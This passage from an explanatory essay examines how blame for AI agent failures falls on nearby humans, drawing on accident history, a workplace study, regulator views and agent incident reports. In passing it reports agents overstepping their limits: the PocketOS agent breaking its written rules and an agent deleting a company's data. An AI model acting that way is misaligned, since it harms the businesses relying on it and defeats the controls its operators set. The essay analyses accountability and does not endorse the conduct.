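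Elish relied mainly on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on mistakes by the operators and pilots, although the design of the automation had left them badly informed or out of practice. These accidents illustrate how blame can shift to human operators, but two cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

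Research from 2026 suggests that something similar happens in offices. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs, an AI system made the decision, such as whether to refuse a loan, and the worker had to explain and defend it. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The researchers chose the 16 workers for contrast, not as a representative sample, and didn't interview the managers or engineers. The workers faced customers' questions, not lawsuits, so the study is more about having to answer for a decision than about legal liability for it.

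Some current advice could make the problem worse. *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 AI experts whether responsible governance would fail if it treated agents as autonomous decision makers, and 72% agreed that it would. The article reporting the results advised companies to name a person accountable for every decision. It also advised them to govern the whole system, including its developers, which is much harder for a company to do.

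A human approval step, which would have prevented the Davos commitment, carries the same risk. A person who sees a request to spend $31,000 can make a meaningful decision about it. But suppose C has an employee approve hundreds of payments a day and shows them only an account number and an amount for each. The employee can't spot one wrong digit, yet C could still cite the approval when something went wrong. A court should therefore ask what the person could see and whether they had the time and power to refuse.

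Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest human. Crane was the head of PocketOS and could tell his story in public, which let him direct attention to his suppliers. An employee who had left the token in the code would have had less opportunity to do so. In the *Benavides* case, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but still made Tesla pay. Comparing fault lets the nearest person show what others could have done, if that person can afford to make the argument.

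### How far the incident reports can be trusted

The best-known agent failures are poor evidence of how often each kind of failure happens. People share stories about agents that delete a company's data in nine seconds, but *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 less dramatic failures from working systems, such as agents that loop until they have used up their budget. Operators probably absorb most of those costs themselves, so the question of who should pay a victim never arises. The famous cases also tend to involve single agents, because one agent deleting a database makes an easier story than an error that passed through three companies.

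The people who tell these stories also have a stake in them. Crane had reason to reassure customers and blame suppliers, and Lee sells the product that Heyneman used. Assistants that book and buy things have drawn similar complaints. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026) attributes a cancelled flight and a $200 restaurant fee to one called Instinct. Without the logs, an outsider often can't tell whether the agent was faulty or the request was vague.

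Regulators have started to take a position before the courts have. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of a "rogue" AI. He said that when AI companies had claimed to lose control of a system, the records later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. The PocketOS agent doesn't fit this well, because it broke its written rules. Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs Ferguson's view yet, and that a real case would still depend on its facts. Yao's division of fault in the Davos case is a scholar's proposal rather than a court judgment.
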